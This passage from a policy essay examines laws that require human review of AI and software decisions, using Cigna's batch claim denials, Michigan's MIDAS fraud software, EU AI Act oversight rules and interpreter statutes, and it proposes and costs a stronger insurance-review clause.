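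| Who may waive it | A federal judge must explain the consequences and approve. Some Massachusetts courts offered delay as the alternative. | Accept a waiver only if choosing the human would mean no extra wait |
| What happens in a shortage | A California judge must record a failed search before appointing a provisional interpreter | Write the fallback into the law and count how often anyone uses it |
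| Do the task or review it | Hospitals need an interpreter for speech but may have a translator check machine-translated text | Allow review only where the reviewer can fix the result before it takes effect |
| What record | Courts often keep only the English | Keep the input, the output and what the reviewer looked at |
| Who pays for error | Usually the person who needed the interpreter | Whoever sets the reviewer's workload |

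Shortages are harder to see when the human only reviews an AI's decisions. A court that runs out of certified Punjabi interpreters has to postpone the hearing or use an uncertified interpreter, and either leaves a trace. An insurer that is short of doctors can give each one more files, and every decision will still have a doctor's signature.

Credentials also work differently for other uses of AI. A medical license shows that a doctor can practice medicine, but it is little evidence that she will notice a wrong recommendation after reviewing dozens of files. Airports test this kind of attention by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners watch. A hospital or insurer could similarly plant errors in the recommendations its doctors review, and a court could plant them in draft translations.

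### What the new laws require

Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy, HB 1806, has one rule for conversation and another for paperwork, much like the federal health care rule on interpreting and translation. According to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), licensed therapists may not use AI to "make independent therapeutic decisions" or "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". They may use it to draft a treatment plan, subject to "review and approval by a licensed professional". The law exempts physicians and allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

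California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers insurers that refuse care as medically unnecessary. That decision must be "made only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" who is competent in the clinical issues and considers the patient's own history. The wording is good because it requires the professional to make the decision, not just approve the software's. But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require a log of what the professional read.

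California enacted its newer law, AB 1979, on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Paubox (2026), a health care email company. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) bars health facilities and doctors' offices from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed person. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care.

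An earlier draft required the professional to exercise that judgment and barred clinical decisions based solely on the software's output. A doctor who can disagree but never does would satisfy the final version. The penalties also became narrower. Earlier drafts would have expanded the scope of a crime by placing these duties on health facilities. The enacted law puts physicians under their medical boards and lets licensing boards seek injunctions against unlicensed practice, so it is less clear what a hospital risks by setting an impossible pace.

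AB 1979 probably doesn't cover medical interpreting, because it protects only tasks that require a license.

Other states have concentrated on insurers, and small differences in wording matter. Nebraska's law says AI can't be the "sole basis" for denying care as medically unnecessary, but a doctor who approves the denial with one click arguably supplies a second basis. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. Utah's law, effective in January 2027, requires that judgment to be separate from the AI's recommendation (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). Texas goes furthest and bars automated systems from making a denial even "partly".

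None of these state laws applies to everyone with private insurance, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, as many large employers do.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stay aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But lawmakers can drop the second check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can do a great deal of harm.

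Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision. Their main advantage over the American laws is that companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These articles don't yet apply to high-risk systems. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the articles will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Translation software may be exempt, because one of the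 Act's recitals gives translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that needn't count as high-risk.

### How Cigna's doctors reviewed claims

Many states required a doctor to review medical denials long before anyone wrote laws about AI. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had handled that duty. Its system, called PXDX, worked like this:

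1. Cigna kept a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
2. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged those that didn't match.
3. The flagged claims went in batches to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signed the denials electronically without opening the patients' files.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in two months. Each month Cigna gave its medical directors a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

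One of the claims Dopke denied came from Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test found the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. It then rejected his appeal because his records showed no previous deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

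Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. It also disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the system produced quick denials. Maryland's insurance regulator said that if doctors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, it would be hard for them to comply with state law.

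Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) propose in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, that a person can fairly be held responsible for a decision if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. Cigna's doctors had the formal power and the medical training, but they didn't have the file in front of them, and 1.2 seconds isn't enough time to read a patient's name and diagnosis.

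Van Terheyden's letter carried a licensed doctor's name, but the requirement was a formality, because Cigna's customers were getting a doctor's signature on decisions that software had made. A court that appoints a certified interpreter at least gets that person's own interpretation.

### Oklahoma's HB 3675

Oklahoma's HB 3675 would have barred insurers from letting AI make a final decision without prior review by a "qualified human professional". According to *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026), a survey by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, the bill did not require the professional to exercise independent judgment or stop her from relying on the software. Cigna could have argued that its batch signatures complied with the bill.

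The bill never got a vote. Its last action, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 3675* (2026), was a referral to the House Rules Committee on February 11, 2026, and the legislature's session ended in May.

The Oklahoma bill had one strong provision, which would have let the state's insurance commissioner audit an insurer's automated systems at any time. An auditor who asked for Cigna's scorecards would have quickly seen the problem. The notice to patients would have had to explain the clinical basis for a denial, according to LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3675* (2026), but Sheppard Mullin found no requirement to tell them that AI was involved.

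### A stronger clause

A legislature could replace the Oklahoma wording with something like this:

1. An insurer may refuse or reduce payment for care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician with experience in the relevant field decides that the care was unnecessary.
2. The physician shall read the patient's records and the treating clinician's reasons, and write down a decision, before seeing any software's recommendation.
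3. At least one in ten of the claims that the insurer sends to the physician shall be claims that its software would have paid.
4. The insurer shall log the software's output, the records the physician opened, the time spent and the decision, and give the log to the patient on request.
5. If no such physician decides the claim within 30 days, the insurer shall pay it.
6. Each year the regulator shall have independent physicians decide a random sample of 400 refused claims without seeing the outcome, and shall publish how many they would have paid.
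7. The insurer shall pay double the amount of the claim to a patient who wins an appeal, and shall not reward physicians for speed or for refusing claims.

The first item doesn't mention AI because PXDX was little more than a list, and a law limited to "artificial intelligence" might not have covered it. Maryland and California avoid this problem by also covering any "algorithm, or other software tool".

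The third item is needed because a doctor who receives only flagged claims knows what the software recommended without being told. The fifth makes the insurer bear the cost of having too few doctors. Interpreter laws have no equivalent, since a court that can't find an interpreter can't rule for the person who needed one on that basis alone.

The clause could still fail if a physician opened a file to start the clock and then looked at something else. The annual sample is the best protection against this, because it tests the decisions themselves, and a rushed doctor can't fake a good result.

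### What the clause would cost

If its reported pace continued all year, Cigna would have issued 1.8 million denials. I assume that a doctor costs the insurer $150 an hour and works 1,800 hours a year. The cost and hours are guesses, but the results are easy to scale.

| Time per claim | Doctor hours a year | Full-time doctors | Cost a year | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 600 | 0.3 | $90,000 | 5 cents |
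| 5 minutes | 150,000 | 83 | $22.5 million | $12.50 |
| 10 minutes | 300,000 | 167 | $45 million | $25 |
| 20 minutes | 600,000 | 333 | $90 million | $50 |

Mixing in claims that the software would have paid adds about a ninth to each figure. The annual sample takes little time by comparison. At ten minutes a claim, 400 claims take about 67 hours, and the result would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

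Cigna has 18 million customers, so reviewing each claim for ten minutes would cost about $2.50 a customer each year. That seems affordable, but whether the insurer would do the reviews depends on how much it saves by refusing claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Reviewing each of those claims for ten minutes would take about 2,970 hours and cost $445,000, which leaves most of the saving. The reviews would cost as much as Cigna saved if they took about 54 minutes each.

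Former insurance executives gave PropPublica a higher cost of a few hundred dollars for each denial that goes through a nurse and then a doctor. At $200, refusing the nerve tests would cost $3.6 million to save $2.4 million, so Cigna would do better to pay for them, as it had done before. The clause might therefore mainly lead insurers to stop refusing cheap tests. If Cigna paid all 1.8 million claims at $135 each, it would spend about $243 million a year, or $13.50 per customer. Some of that would go to useless tests, a few of which would lead to unnecessary treatment.

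*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) proposes a cheaper design in which software decides first and human experts step in only when somebody appeals. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. At ten minutes each, reviewing those appeals would take 15,000 hours a year, the work of about eight doctors.

Appeals can't correct the 95% of denials that nobody contests. If one denial in ten is wrong, and people with wrong denials appeal no more often than anyone else, then 180,000 wrong denials a year lead to 9,000 corrections, and 171,000 people pay a bill they don't owe. A House committee's letter to Cigna, described in a later ProPublica article, cited an overturn rate of about 80% for appeals of certain other denials. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the rate for all denials should be lower, but the figure is still a reason to check the ones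 that aren't appealed. Appeals also favor people like van Terheyden, a doctor who persisted for seven months. Someone who speaks little English would have a harder time with even the first letter.

Cohen's design is better suited to decisions where the affected person knows at once that something is wrong and can complain easily. The regulator could combine it with a yearly random sample to find out whether the majority who didn't complain had accepted correct decisions or given up.

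### Reviewers who couldn't do the task themselves

Reviewing insurance claims is fairly similar to court interpreting. A claims doctor could decide the case without the software, and a second doctor can check her decision by reading the same file, just as a second bilingual person can check an interpreter's work from a recording. Giving claims doctors more time would therefore fix much of what went wrong at Cigna.

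A translator reviewing a draft can compare it with the English original, but many people who oversee AI have nothing similar to check against. Hospitals use software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by combining more measurements than a nurse could weigh in her head. When the software gives a high score to a patient who looks well, neither the nurse nor a colleague can redo the calculation. The nurse can learn whether the score was right only by seeing whether the patient gets sick, and perhaps not even then, because treatment may have prevented the illness.

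A rule requiring a clinician to "review and validate" each sepsis score would produce signatures with little actual review. Hawaii considered a rule of this kind for AI that makes or substantially influences important health care decisions, but the bill failed. Civil Beat's *SB 2281* (2026) shows that the bill would have required a qualified "natural person" to evaluate each output and then "validate or override" it. It would also have required regular performance evaluations of the software, which would have been more useful for a sepsis score.

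For predictions like these, the assurance has to come from results over many patients. A hospital can count how many patients with high scores and how many with low scores developed sepsis, and check whether either number changes after a software update. The nurse still has the narrower role of supplying information the software lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that recommends a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can see that the assumption is wrong without understanding the rest of the calculation.

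A human requirement is also harder to limit to risky cases in interpreting than in insurance. Software can approve insurance claims with little risk to the patient, so a law can require a human only for refusals. A mistranslation can hurt either side of a case, and nobody can tell in advance which sentences are safe to leave to a machine.

### Deciding what the human is for

Crootof and colleagues call the usual approach the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that software is fast but inflexible and that people are slow but sensible, so they add a person and expect to get the strengths of both. They can just as easily end up with a person who is too slow to use the software's speed and too rushed to use her own judgment.

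Michigan's unemployment agency is a discouraging example. Its MIDAS software accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed, so review may not explain the whole gap. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud finding. The audit's figures suggest that more than four in ten accusations could still be false under that remedy.

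Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons for wanting a person involved. She might correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, or explain decisions. Her presence might protect the dignity of the person affected, make someone answerable, or show that a human took part. She might also slow the process down, preserve a job, or help people use the system. The purpose affects what the law has to provide. A reviewer who corrects errors needs time and the original file. Someone who takes over in an emergency needs regular practice, which she won't get if the software normally does everything.

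Some of these purposes don't depend on accuracy. A prisoner may reasonably want a person to explain why he didn't get parole, even if software would decide just as well. Someone who thinks therapy should be a relationship with another person could still object to an AI therapist that gets good results. A legislature that requires a human for a reason like these should state it, because otherwise it will end up defending the rule with claims about safety that a good study could refute.

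Accountability is the most dangerous purpose to leave vague in a human requirement. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards. Control of the steering then passed between stations, and the indicator showing which station had it was so small that neither helmsman noticed the change. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers. The captain was legally accountable, but punishing him did little to make the people who chose and designed the system more careful.

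Elish's moral crumple zone describes the same problem, which is why the draft clause fines the insurer. A doctor who refuses 121,000 claims also deserves some blame, and her medical board could investigate. But if she quit, the insurer would give her replacement the same scorecard.

### Do these laws mainly protect professions?

A requirement to use a professional also guarantees the professional some work, which Crootof and colleagues call the "warm body" role. Doctors' groups have supported the insurance laws. The Arizona Medical Association backed its state's law, according to Becker's *New Arizona law bars AI from final say in denials*, and the American Medical Association argued for limits on insurers' AI before a national group of insurance legislators. Insurers told the same group that a model law was premature. Both sides have a financial interest in their arguments about patient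 safety, because paid claims are income for doctors and an expense for insurers.

A human requirement can also make results worse. In an article excerpted in EDRM's *Robophobia* (2022), law professor Andrew Woods argues that keeping humans in the loop often "eliminates the advantages of having an automated system" and sometimes does active harm. If software becomes better than the professionals, their overrides will on average be mistakes. A legislature that wrote its rule when the software was poor may not revisit it for decades. Delaware's 2026 law barring nonhuman entities from holding a license as a doctor or nurse has no exception for software that outperforms both.

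The objection is strongest where the alternative to software is no service. Illinois's ban on AI therapy doesn't provide a therapist to someone who can't find or afford one, and she may turn to a general chatbot that nobody designed or tested for therapy. A tenant faces the same problem when a hearing goes ahead without an interpreter because the court may not use an app. The Illinois law is also harder to defend purely as a safety measure because it exempts physicians, although medical boards supervise them separately.

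The objection is much weaker for insurance denials. Georgia's law, for example, expressly lets insurers use AI to automate tasks and take part in decisions. It requires a licensed provider to review and approve only refusals, so patients whose claims the software approves lose nothing. An insurer with excellent software would still have to pay doctors to confirm correct refusals, but $25 per review is a tolerable price for finding the wrong ones.

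Legislators could deal with much of the problem by writing an exemption into the law. The regulator would set a test in advance, in which judges compare the software with licensed people on the same cases without knowing which is which. Singh and colleagues tested their interpreting app in much this way. Software that passed could do that task without a human, but would lose the permission if later samples showed it getting worse. Permission would have to be specific, since an app that passes in Spanish may do very badly in Burmese.

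Someone still has to set the pass mark, and a medical board has a reason to set it too high, while an agency that pays for the service has a reason to set it too low, as Ohio's courts did when they lowered the passing scores for interpreters during a shortage. Publishing the test cases afterward, with the software's and the humans' scores, would let outsiders judge whether the mark was fair.

Utah is trying a version of this under a state program that relaxes some rules for supervised trials. Silverboard and colleagues report that AI can renew certain routine prescriptions there for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose, and a doctor's approval of a routine renewal may add little. The trial will be informative only if Utah also measures how often doctors make mistakes on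 the same kind of renewal.
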